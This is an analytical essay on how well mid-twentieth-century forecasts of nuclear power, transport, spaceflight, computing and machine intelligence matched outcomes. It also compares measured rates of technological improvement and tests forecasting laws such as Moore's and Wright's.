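The AEC's lowest case in 1974 was meant to be pessimistic. It allowed for late equipment, strikes, poor labour productivity and continued regulatory delays to new plants, but still came to 850 gigawatts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted that case for its own planning and considered it representative of the forecasts that seemed likely to come true. Only the Ford Foundation's conservation scenarios bracketed the outcome of about 100 reactors, and analysts treated that future as the result of a policy choice to use less energy, not as something that might happen without one.

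Errors this large can build up from several smaller ones, because a forecast of nuclear capacity depends on total energy use, the share of energy used to make electricity, and the share of electricity that comes from reactors. Interior overestimated total energy use by a factor of 1.9. The engineer Chauncey Starr expected power stations to take 50 per cent of the country's energy by 2000, but they took 33 per cent, so he was too high by a factor of 1.5. Together, those two errors would make a forecast of electricity almost three times too high. Overestimating nuclear power's share by another factor of three would make the nuclear forecast about nine times too high, which is roughly the error in the AEC's lowest case. These figures come from different forecasters, so the calculation is only an illustration.

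The AEC's forecasts had not always been too high. At the end of 1967, Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, reviewed the agency's estimates of nuclear capacity in 1980. They had risen from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 60–90 in 1964, 80–110 in 1966 and 120–170 in 1967. The country actually had about 52 gigawatts in 1980. The 1962 estimate was too low, but it was closer than the midpoint of any later range, and the 1967 range was the furthest off. The AEC's 1962 forecast for 1970 was also close, at 5 gigawatts against an actual 5.8.

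The forecasts rose because reactor orders were rising, but those orders were misleading. *Resources* reported a suspicion that manufacturers were quoting prices below cost to establish the new technology. General Electric partly confirmed this in early 1967, when it said that commitments made to win customers were still hurting its earnings. Equipment prices then rose by perhaps 30 per cent. *Resources* also warned at the time that nobody yet had enough operating experience to confirm the expected costs.

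U.S. utilities had ordered 246 gigawatts of nuclear plant in all and cancelled about 110 gigawatts by the early 1980s, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. These cancellations made even ten-year forecasts unreliable. In 1975 the industry expected the country to have 176 gigawatts by 1984, most of it from plants already running, under construction or on order. The country still had only 99 gigawatts in 1994.

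### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous nuclear forecast contained no explicit price. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He spoke at a hopeful time for the industry. President Eisenhower had signed the law creating a private nuclear power industry on 30 August, and work on the first large American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, had begun on 6 September (Holl, Anders and Buck 1985).

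Strauss's speech dealt with fission, the process used in the reactors that utilities went on to build, though defenders of nuclear power have often said he meant fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, examined their claim in *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence for it in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles", Strauss repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955 he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

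The phrase was not an official forecast. Strauss told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions and that these were his own. Electricity companies disliked the slogan from the start. The president of one Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and even if it were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Wellock finds more sober assessments of nuclear costs inside the AEC as well. The capacity forecasts are better evidence of official overconfidence, since the AEC's own forecasting staff produced them and other agencies used them for planning.

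### Record speeds

Strauss predicted cheap electricity in a passage that also promised fast, effortless travel by sea and air. Transport forecasters could point to a 25-fold increase in speed over fourteen years, from Chuck Yeager's flight at about 700 miles an hour in 1947 to Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth at about 17,500 in April 1961.

In May 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, extended the curve in an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative". *PREDICTION*, a 1990s post on an internet mailing list, quotes his forecast that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". Each doubling on Stine's curve took less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, then an endless series of doublings fits into twenty years and the line becomes vertical. Under ordinary exponential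 growth, where every doubling takes the same time, the speed would be finite at every date.

Stine called such results "baffling" and may not have expected readers to take the date literally. He was writing for a magazine audience, not a government. Still, he treated the curve as evidence about the future, and its predictions failed almost at once. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, only about 40 percent faster than Gagarin, and nobody went faster in the next half-century.

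A longer run of data would not have helped forecasters. The Technium describes a slide by George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic, on which the top speed of vehicles climbs steadily for about two centuries before levelling off. Uncrewed probes have since gone far faster by falling towards the Sun, so the curve depends on what counts as a vehicle. The speed records were also a poor guide to ordinary travel. Gagarin reached his speed in a rocket, and airline passengers could not buy a trip at anything like that speed.

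*STINE*, a mailing-list post, reports that in 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary predicted hypersonic aircraft that would carry people anywhere on Earth in under forty minutes by the late 1980s. He was badly wrong about transport, but in the same forecast he correctly predicted faxes, satellite telephones and something like the internet.

### Supersonic airliners and space

The demand forecast usually quoted from the American supersonic programme of the 1960s is about 500 aircraft by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, before a prototype had flown, so nobody tested that forecast directly. The best available comparison is the Anglo-French Concorde. Only 14 entered airline service, all with the British and French national carriers, and they stopped flying in 2003. This is weaker evidence than a count of reactors, because a different aircraft might have sold better. But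 it is hard to believe that a market for 500 existed when no airline outside Britain and France bought a Concorde.

Early forecasts of spaceflight were too cautious. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, *Look* magazine published a timetable, based on what it called the best-informed opinion, that put the first piloted satellite between 1970 and 1980. Gizmodo's *Space Travel Predictions from Look Magazine, 1957* finds the timetable surprisingly cautious. Yuri Gagarin orbited Earth in 1961, nine years before the earliest of those dates. *Look* also predicted that readers who could expect to live to the end of the century would see a Moon landing, which came in 1969.

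By 1964, when the race to the Moon was receiving large amounts of money, RAND's experts were making the opposite error and forecast a lunar base for 1984. In 1969 an official Space Task Group offered President Nixon options that included a landing on Mars in the 1980s. There is still no lunar base, and nobody has been to Mars. The Task Group's dates were proposals that depended on funding, so it would be unfair to score them as unconditional predictions. They show what officials thought engineers could do with enough funding, which remains untested.

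### Booms, limits and causes

Forecasts for both spaceflight and reactors were too low before a boom and much too high at its height, because forecasters took the most recent pace as normal. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2018) makes a related criticism of a 1950s graph of human progress that started in 1900. Because the late nineteenth century was a time of exceptional technical change, a graph that started a couple of decades earlier would not have shown the same smooth acceleration.

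Some forecasts failed even though they rested on a long, steady trend rather than an unusually fast period. American electricity production had doubled in almost every decade since the beginning of the century, so utilities that expected another doubling in the 1970s were relying on some seventy years of experience. Growth then fell from 7.1 per cent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 per cent between 1973 and 1982. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, most utilities had used simple trend lines that took no account of economic growth or of how customers respond to prices. They lowered their forecasts every year after 1974, but slowly. In 1977 they still expected the country to have about 75 gigawatts more capacity in 1982 than it did.

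These forecasters had no explanation of why the trend existed or what could end it. Starr's forecast is the clearest example. The share of energy going into electricity had been growing by 2.6 per cent a year, and Starr extended that trend to 50 per cent in 2000. At that rate the share would exceed 100 per cent after about 2027, which is impossible. Growth had to slow at some point, but Starr's method provided no way to predict when.

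The California Energy Commission did better in the 1970s by asking what people used electricity for. Households in the Sacramento valley had been buying air conditioners since the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly all of them had one. Demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as it had, so the commission correctly concluded that growth in electricity use would slow. This reasoning could also have failed if people had built bigger houses or cooled them more, as Craig and colleagues point out, but anyone could see and check its assumptions.

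A more elaborate model does not necessarily explain causes better. Hudson and Jorgensen's model was far more sophisticated than a trend line, but its forecast was almost as bad as the revised trend. One study of utilities' forecasts between 1972 and 1982 found that statistical models of the economy did no better than trend lines and judgement. These models relied on past relationships between income, prices and energy use, so they failed when those relationships changed.

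### Forecasters with something to sell

Many of these forecasts came from organisations that stood to gain if people believed them. Craig and colleagues say that a 1962 AEC report on electricity demand was designed to sell nuclear power plants. They give President Nixon's 1973 plan to end oil imports by 1980 as a cruder example. The accompanying graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than when the plan began.

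Self-interest doesn't explain the whole pattern. The AEC wanted to promote reactors just as much in 1962 as in 1967, yet its 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low and its 1967 forecast was about three times too high. The Interior Department had no reactors to promote and still overestimated energy use by a factor of nearly two. Utilities presumably believed the forecasts, since they invested their own money based on them and had spent almost $10 billion on the larger abandoned nuclear projects by the early 1980s. Lovins also had a cause to promote, and his forecast was closer than almost anyone's. The AEC's interest in promoting reactors did not create the rising trend, but it probably made the agency slower to question the trend and readier to publish the result.

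The forecasts that can be checked are also a skewed sample. Government agencies and large institutes published their numbers, other agencies compiled them, and libraries kept the reports. The Cleveland executive who called cheap atomic power a myth left no figure for 2000 to compare with what happened. Such sceptics may have been common or rare in the power companies. The record therefore shows that official planners expected too much, but not how often engineers in general did.

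Nearly all of the dozens of energy forecasts went wrong because American energy use stopped rising in step with the economy after 1973, so they were not separate failures. RAND's space forecasts similarly failed together when the Moon programme wound down. If energy use had kept rising with the economy, most of the energy forecasts might have looked respectable.

Energy planners had to make numerical forecasts decades ahead because power stations take years to build and run for decades. Nobody had the same need to forecast how many households would own a computer in 2000, so most of the evidence of what people expected from computers is in prose rather than figures.

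## What was written about computers and thinking machines

*As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), the first well-known text on personal computing, appeared before any general-purpose electronic computer had been publicly announced. Bush argued that inventors had spent years extending people's physical powers and had neglected the powers of the mind. He had coordinated the war work of about six thousand American scientists, and wanted them to turn next to making the world's store of knowledge easier to use. As an example, he described the memex, a desk that would hold "all his books, records, and communications" on microfilm and show them on screens. Its owner could consult them at great speed, link one document to another, and follow the links again later.

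"As We May Think", Vannevar Bush's essay of July 1945, correctly predicted personally owned machines and linked documents, but wrongly expected them to rely on microfilm. It also predicted that future calculating machines would run at least a hundred times faster than those of the day. The ENIAC, which the US Army unveiled seven months later, did 5,000 additions a second, compared with about three for Harvard's electromechanical Mark I. A condensed reprint carried an editors' headline about a world in which machines "will start to think", but Bush expected machines to help with repetitive thought and leave creative thought to people.

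In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran the Pentagon's computing research, logged his working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think by looking things up, plotting graphs and doing sums. A computer could do that work if it could converse with its user, but the large computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to be reserved for one person. He therefore imagined "thinking centres", ten or fifteen years away, that would combine a library with a computer and divide the cost among many users on leased lines.

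Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, gave a reason to expect that cost to fall sharply. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moore's law*, *Electronics* magazine asked him in 1965 to predict the industry's next ten years. The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about once a year, and Moore thought a chip might hold 65,000 by 1975. That meant ten doublings from about 64, a 1,024-fold increase. In his article for the magazine, he also expected home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", so even he was unsure whether people would own the machine or rent time on someone else's.

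Kahn and Wiener went further still on computing power. In their 1967 book they measured a computer by the size of its memory divided by the time it took to add two numbers, and thought this measure had been rising tenfold every two or three years. They calculated that if this continued to 2000, computers would improve by a factor of between a hundred billion and ten quadrillion. On this measure, the largest supercomputers of 2000 were very roughly ten trillion times better than the best machine of the mid-1960s, if their thousands of processors are counted together. That is within the predicted range, so Kahn and Wiener did not underrate the growth of computing power. Judges later rated the entries on business computing and cheap worldwide communication among the best on Kahn and Wiener's list.

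### A briefing with figures

RAND's trustees and a group of Air Force advisers heard a more detailed forecast in November 1965. The published version, *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (Ware, 1966), compared the previous decade with the next.

| Measure | Change, 1955–65 | Expected change, 1965–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million operations | 300 times lower | 300 times lower |
| Speed | 200 times higher | 200 times higher |
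| Size of processor and memory | 10 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
| All computers in the US, additions per second | 400 times more | 400 times more, or 20 on a cautious view |

Ware's forecast of speed was too high. He expected about a billion operations a second by the mid-1970s, but the Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, peaked at 160 million, and machines passed a billion only in the mid-1980s. He also expected circuit density to rise about 70-fold by the early 1970s. That is roughly six doublings in six or seven years, which is close to Moore's rate.

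Ware concluded from these trends that computers would be "small, powerful, plentiful, and inexpensive" from the early 1970s. Anyone who wanted computing power would have either a console connected to a central machine or a small machine of their own. By the 1980s a student's computer might be the size of a small cereal box, and most homes would have a console or computer as a shared family appliance. Small machines arrived roughly on time, since hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800 as a kit for about $400 in 1975. The forecast for homes was about fifteen years too early. The Census Bureau found a computer in 8 per cent of American households in 1984 and did not find one in half of them until 2000.

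Much of the rest of the briefing has aged well. Ware expected a home's voice, video and data traffic to travel digitally over one broadband cable, and people to encrypt their messages with small personal computers. He also warned that linked data banks would let any agency that wanted to watch people closely do so. RAND's Delphi panel expected surveillance later. Gordon and Helmer place centralised wiretapping after an item dated 2024 on the panel's automation chart, which is in date order. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that American intelligence was already collecting telephone records in bulk.

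The briefing went wrong where it expected computers to control something other than information. Ware thought that better models of the atmosphere could lead to control of the weather, so that crops would grow in the deserts of Nevada and California and the Government Printing Office would sell an annual schedule of rain and snow. Faster computers greatly improved weather forecasts, but they did not supply the energy needed to move a storm, a difficulty that Ware mentioned but did not address.

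### What the forecasters missed

The strongest case that people underrated computing concerns computer ownership. In 1963 the United States had about 20,000 computers, according to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, or one for every 9,500 people. Digital Equipment's PDP-8, which was very cheap for its time, cost $18,000 when it went on sale in 1965. At prices like these, Bell's shared national utility seemed sensible.

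The home computer was still a familiar idea. It came first in the headline of N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000*, an August 1967 newspaper report on the papers of Bell's commission. The report mentions home computers alongside programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night, which suggests how exotic they seemed. Those who took the idea more seriously usually imagined one machine per household or student. They did not describe people owning several, or computers cheap enough to build into things nobody thinks of as computers. Thirty years later Bell and Gray (1997), in *Revolution Yet to Happen*, could point to computers in pacemakers and carburettors. Moore had foreseen automatic controls for cars, but only in passing, in an article about chips.

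The forecasts were more clearly wrong about software. Ware told the trustees that "we are solving the programming problem". He expected cheap hardware to leave spare power for making machines easy to use, so that users would no more need to program than drivers need to be mechanics. He was right about users, but somebody still had to write the programs. In October 1968, experts at a NATO conference in Garmisch discussed a "software crisis" of late and unreliable programs. In 1969 IBM announced that it would charge for much of its software separately from its machines, which helped create a market for other companies' programs. Forecasters who expected programming to become easy had little reason to expect one of the world's largest industries to grow out of it.

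Wang lists the internet and software among the things that *Popular Mechanics* did not foresee. Specialists came much closer. Licklider and Robert Taylor wrote in 1968 that people would soon communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face, and a year later the Pentagon's ARPANET linked its first four sites. Ware quoted a RAND colleague's list of expectations for the 1970s, which included cheap information and large data banks open to the public. But these writers mostly imagined the public consulting information that institutions supplied, and they did not describe an open network where anyone could attach a machine and publish.

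Forecasters partly anticipated search. The memex was a device for finding things again, and Gordon and Helmer's panel expected automatic libraries and automated searches of legal information, but these forecasters were imagining a better library. "A Logic Named Joe", a 1946 story by Murray Leinster that one of Wang's readers recommends, came closer to the search engine. In the story, household terminals draw on shared stores of data, until one of them starts answering any question, including how to get away with murder. Leinster also foresaw some of the search engine's problems, but no planner seems to have used his idea.

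The specialists expected enormous growth in computing power, and sometimes expected too much too soon. They underrated how far the price of hardware would eventually fall, how many machines each person would own, and how much of the world's business would move onto them. "Underrated computation" is therefore too broad a description of their mistake.

### Quotations that do not survive checking

Two quotations often used to show that people underrated computers are worthless as evidence. Lists of bad predictions quote Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers, but nobody has found a source from the time. The quotation most likely comes from a shareholders' meeting in 1953, when his son, Thomas Watson Jr, said that IBM had expected five orders from a sales tour for a new machine and had got eighteen. The estimate was too low, but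 it covered only one tour. The same lists quote Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment as saying in 1977 that nobody would want a computer at home. Olsen said he had meant a computer that ran the house, and 1977 is too late for the period covered here.

Two other quotations are better supported. *Popular Mechanics* suggested in 1949 that future computers might weigh only one and a half tons, against the ENIAC's thirty. B. V. Bowden, who sold some of the first British computers, recalled in 1970 that the mathematician Douglas Hartree had told him that three machines then under construction could do all the calculations Britain would ever need, and that nobody else could afford one. Bowden was remembering a conversation from some twenty years earlier, so the wording is uncertain, but in his account Hartree made the same assumption about cost as the planners of shared computers.

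### Machines that think

Forecasts of machine intelligence, by contrast, were mostly too optimistic. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would hold a typed conversation so well that after five minutes an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from person. He was right about the storage, since a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the memory of a good home computer in 2000. But no program of 2000 came near passing the test. In experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2024, more than twenty years after Turing's date, people took the language model GPT-4 for a human about half the time.

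Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the standard work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In 1958 they published four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics considered valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He did not expect this to cause mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest.

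In 1954 an IBM computer translated Russian sentences with six rules of grammar and a vocabulary of 250 words, as Wang notes. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the work at Georgetown University, then said that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. Adding words and rules proved much harder than the demonstration suggested, because the right translation of a word often depends on what the sentence is about. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and funding largely stopped.

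Gordon and Helmer's automation panel, answering in 1963 and 1964, gave more careful dates. In one round the organisers asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked instead when a machine would be able to take standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that the machine only had to respond to printed English questions, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with the middle half of answers between 1984 and 2000. This final date is a forecast of test performance, which is a much lower standard than the one in the original question.

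| Forecast | Due | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert: useful translation in important fields | 1957–59 | About 2009, by Mullins's dating |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1968 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1968 | Disputed |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1968 | Not met |
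| Gordon and Helmer: widespread automatic decisions by management | 1979 | No clear date; not by 1984 |
| Simon: any work a man can do | 1985 | Not met by 2026 |
| Gordon and Helmer: IQ score above 150 | 1990 | Mid-2020s |
| Gordon and Helmer: brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence | 2010 or 2020 | Not met by 2026 |

Two of these verdicts depend on definitions. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, but a mathematician had posed the problem. A strict reader would not count the forecast as met until the 2020s, when AI systems began to settle famous open questions. The brain link has two dates because two panels answered the question, and many of their members thought it would never happen. Surgeons have since implanted devices that let paralysed people control a computer by thought, but these restore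 an ability rather than extend intelligence.

The IQ forecast was about 35 years too early. Roughly one person in 2,300 reaches a score of 150, and no machine could take a general test of this kind until language models could read questions and diagrams together. According to the anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI, the investor Masayoshi Son said in 2017 that computers would surpass humans on IQ tests within a year, and none did. The leading models had reached the panel's mark less than a decade later. The test turned out to be a much easier target than the general ability it was meant to measure. Simon's claim about all human work is still unmet, because AI systems in 2026 do a great deal of office and programming work but robots cannot do most of what plumbers or nurses do.

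### Automation and jobs

People who expected thinking machines soon also expected them to take over work soon. Gordon and Helmer's chart puts the automation of office work and services, displacing a quarter of the labour force, no later than 1979, and household robots between 1979 and 1990. Almost all the panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The organisers warned that most of the population might become "economically useless".

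Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, from the mid-1960s, reports that some of the more radical forecasters expected as little as 2 per cent of the workforce to have jobs eventually, and that an IBM economist expected a twenty-hour week, perhaps within a century. According to Luu, Jacque Fresco's book *Looking Forward* (1969) rests partly on the belief that computers could solve almost any problem. Luu found no accurate predictions among those in the book that were already due.

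American employment instead rose from about 69 million people in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979. Computers did replace some clerks, but the panel overestimated what a machine could do without a person and how quickly offices would reorganise around it. Forecasters misjudged deployment here too, in this case by expecting too much of it.

Writers at the time disagreed about automation's effects. A writer in The New York Review of Books asked whether automation posed any wholly new problem, and objected that the alarm rested on spectacular examples when the question was how automation affected the whole economy. Commentary cited a government estimate that automation had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, but noted that others disputed it.

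### Later predictions, and typical opinion

Forecasters continued to give early dates for machine intelligence after Simon. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Simon's forecast of twenty years falls within that range. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

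If forecasters keep predicting human-level AI in about twenty years for half a century, most of them cannot have been tracking real progress. A twenty-year forecast will eventually be right even if people make it out of habit, so Armstrong and Sotala's result does not show that human-level AI must always be far off. The result covers only people who chose to name a date in public. Forecasts made since 2022 are based on much more capable systems and need a separate test.

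The whole documentary record is selective in the same way. Simon and Newell were founders of their field, and people remember their forecasts because they were bold and wrong. Sceptics published too, and RAND itself issued a hostile report on artificial intelligence by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1965, the year of Simon's claim about all human work. The popular book *Computers* (Thomas, 1965) opens with a foreword about a "computer revolution" already under way, so general readers also encountered enthusiasm. None of these texts shows what most engineers or readers believed.

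A slightly later poll suggests that typical opinion was more cautious. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach the level of an adult human. Most thought it would take at least fifty years. They answered after a decade of disappointments, so they may have been more hopeful in 1958. But given the poll, it is unsafe to treat Simon and Newell as representative of their profession. It is equally unsafe to assume that most engineers of the 1960s shared either Ware's confidence that families would soon have computers or Hartree's belief that almost nobody would need one.

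## Measured rates of improvement across technologies

It is easier to establish how fast the technologies of the 1960s improved than what most engineers of the time expected. Researchers have assembled long performance records for dozens of technologies. In some of these records, the annual rate of improvement for calculating machines was about ten times the rate for batteries.

### Choosing a measure and fitting a rate

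No single number captures how good a computer is, because speed, memory, size and price all matter. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe the usual way round this. They start from what a technology is for and construct a measure of how well it does that job, including the factors that matter to buyers. For solar panels the measure is watts per dollar. They then collect values from different years and fit a curve of the form

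q = q₀ × e^(kt)

where q₀ is performance at the start, t is the number of years since then, e is about 2.718, and k is the improvement rate. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies performance by the same amount, the curve becomes a straight line with slope k.

Researchers often quote k as a percentage. For slow technologies, this is almost the same as yearly growth, since a k of 3 per cent means growth of 3.05 per cent a year. For fast technologies, yearly growth is well above k. A k of 35 per cent means growth of 42 per cent a year, and a k of 69 per cent means performance doubles every year.

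The fit normally uses only record-breaking values, so it describes the best machine available in each year and not the typical one in use.

### Information and energy over a century

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, used similar measures to compare more than a hundred years of progress in storing, moving and transforming information and energy. Transforming information means calculating, and transforming energy means turning fuel or electricity into motion with engines, turbines and motors. Koh and Magee left out nuclear fission and fusion. Most of their series begin in the late nineteenth century and end around 2005.

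| Operation | Information, yearly progress | Energy, yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | 20.8% | 2.8% per kilogram, 3.7% per litre |
| Storing, per dollar | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| Moving | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| Moving, per dollar | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| Transforming | 36.8% | 5.3% per kilogram, 4.6% per litre |
| Transforming, per dollar | 30.9% | 6.4% |

Information technology improved faster than energy technology in every row. The gap is narrowest for moving, where progress in energy is measured by the power a line carries multiplied by the distance it covers. Much of the gain on that measure disappears once construction costs are included, because higher voltages and longer lines cost more. Koh and Magee warn that their cost figures for power lines are unreliable, but they think the slow progress per dollar is real.

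Measured progress showed little sign of levelling off, even where a particular device had stopped improving, because another device usually took over. For example, lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones in energy per kilogram without a break in the trend. The clear exception was engine power per dollar, which had barely improved in about sixty years. Engineers may have been working on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions instead, which this measure doesn't count. Still, mid-century forecasters predicted great advances in transport while buyers were getting hardly any more engine power for their money.

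### Estimates for nearly all patented technologies

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated rates for technologies whose improvement nobody had measured directly. They took 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and sorted 97 per cent of them into 1,757 technologies. They then inferred each technology's rate from how central its patents were in the citation network. A central patent lies on many of the citation chains that link earlier inventions to later ones. Among 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had generally improved faster, so the researchers fitted an equation to those 30 and applied it to the others.

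The average rate was 19 per cent a year, but a few very fast technologies raise that figure. More than 60 per cent of the technologies improved by less than 12.5 per cent a year. The estimated rates were 43 per cent for semiconductor devices, 14 per cent for combustion engines, 9 per cent for electric motors and 3 per cent for candles. Software for managing networks had the highest rate, 229 per cent, which as a value of k means an almost tenfold improvement every year.

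Only 201 technologies improved faster than integrated circuits, for which the researchers use a rate of 36.5 per cent. These included 106 of the 174 technologies in computing and communications, but only about 6 per cent of the rest. One of the twenty fastest is a transport technology, but it is software that monitors and controls car engines.

The 30 technologies with measured improvement rates provide a check on the patent method. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives both the measured rate and the patent-based estimate for each. The estimates come from an equation closely related to the one Singh and colleagues used.

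| Technology | Measure | Years of data | Measured rate | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33% | 102% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36% | 44% |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 12% | 6% |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 6% | 12% |
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3% | 8% |
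| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 9% | 7% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 10% | 16% |

The patent estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies, which is a fairly weak result given that the equation was fitted to these same technologies. For electronic computation, it is three times too high. The software figures deserve even less trust, because 229 per cent a year is far above the fastest measured rate among the 30, which was 65 per cent for optical communication. The evidence that computing improved much faster than engines is still solid, because the direct measurements agree.

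Rates of improvement varied among ways of generating electricity. Wind and solar power improved by about 10 per cent a year, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of coal, after inflation, has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Forecasters expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, but the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants generally rose by a factor of two or three.

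The aircraft figure is surprisingly high, at twice the rate for combustion engines. This is partly because the measure multiplies passengers by speed, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Concorde was faster than a Boeing 747 but rates lower on this measure. It carried about 100 people at about 1,350 miles an hour, or 135,000 passenger-miles an hour, while a 747 carried about 370 people at 560 miles an hour, or about 207,000.

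The figure also depends on the series ending in 1975. Another 35 years at the same rate would have multiplied performance by about 70. The Airbus A380 of 2007, the largest airliner of the following decades, seats about 525 people and flies no faster than the 747, so the actual gain was about 40 per cent.

### One growth rate for everything

When rates differ this much, a single assumption can lead a forecaster both to overrate transport and energy and to underrate computation. Suppose a forecaster in 1965 assumed that every technology would improve by 10 per cent a year for the next 35 years. Compounded, that is a 28-fold improvement (1.10^35).

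A technology that improved by 3 per cent a year, roughly the rate for batteries in Koh and Magee's data, would be only 2.8 times better by 2000, so the forecast overrates it by a factor of ten. At 35 per cent a year, roughly the rate for calculating machines, a technology would be about 36,000 times better, and the forecast underrates it by a factor of about 1,300.

The forecaster in this example is not biased towards rockets or against computers. The guess of 10 per cent is reasonable, since it is close to the rate of a typical technology in the patent estimates. A different uniform rate would not have helped much. The rate that spreads the error evenly, about 18 per cent, still produces forecasts that are wrong by a factor of more than 100 in both directions.

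The arithmetic shows that assuming a uniform rate of improvement would be enough to produce the pattern, but not that forecasters assumed one. Kahn, Wiener and Ware clearly did not, since they expected computers to improve far faster than 10 per cent a year. A uniform rate better describes the thinking of people who considered "progress" in general, such as Kay's imagined observer of 1966, who projects the historic pace of change forward.

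It also cannot explain the forecasts for aircraft. A 1965 forecaster who studied only aircraft and knew their exact rate of improvement would still have been badly wrong, because that rate collapsed soon afterwards. Researchers have tested many technologies at once to see how often this happens.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Those tests mostly concern two formulas. The general form of Moore's law relates the cost of a technology to time alone:

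cost = p₀ × e^(−mt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and m is the rate at which cost falls. Moore's prediction was about components on a chip, but the formula can describe any product whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Theodore Wright proposed the other formula in 1936, from the manufacture of aeroplanes. It relates cost to x, the total number of units that an industry has ever made:

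cost = B × x^(−w)

B is a constant, and w sets how fast makers learn. Each doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same fraction, which is 20 per cent if w is 0.32.

Moore's law suggests that costs fall over time whatever anyone does, while Wright's law suggests that they fall because people make more of a technology. If Wright's law is right, a government could speed up progress by buying more.

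Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart in practice. If an industry doubles its total output every four years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as in Wright's law, then the cost falls by about 5.4 per cent a year, as in Moore's law. In general, if total output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law with exponent w matches Moore's law with rate m when w = m/g. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every industry it examined, and that this relation held closely.

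A drawback of Wright's law is that a forecaster has to predict output before predicting cost. The Atomic Energy Commission's lowest 1972 forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was about eight times too high, or three doublings. Even if reactors had followed Wright's law perfectly, with costs falling 20 per cent for each doubling of output, a planner who relied on an output forecast eight times too high would have expected a cost about half the true one.

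### Testing the curves as forecasts

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws, along with four other formulas, on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

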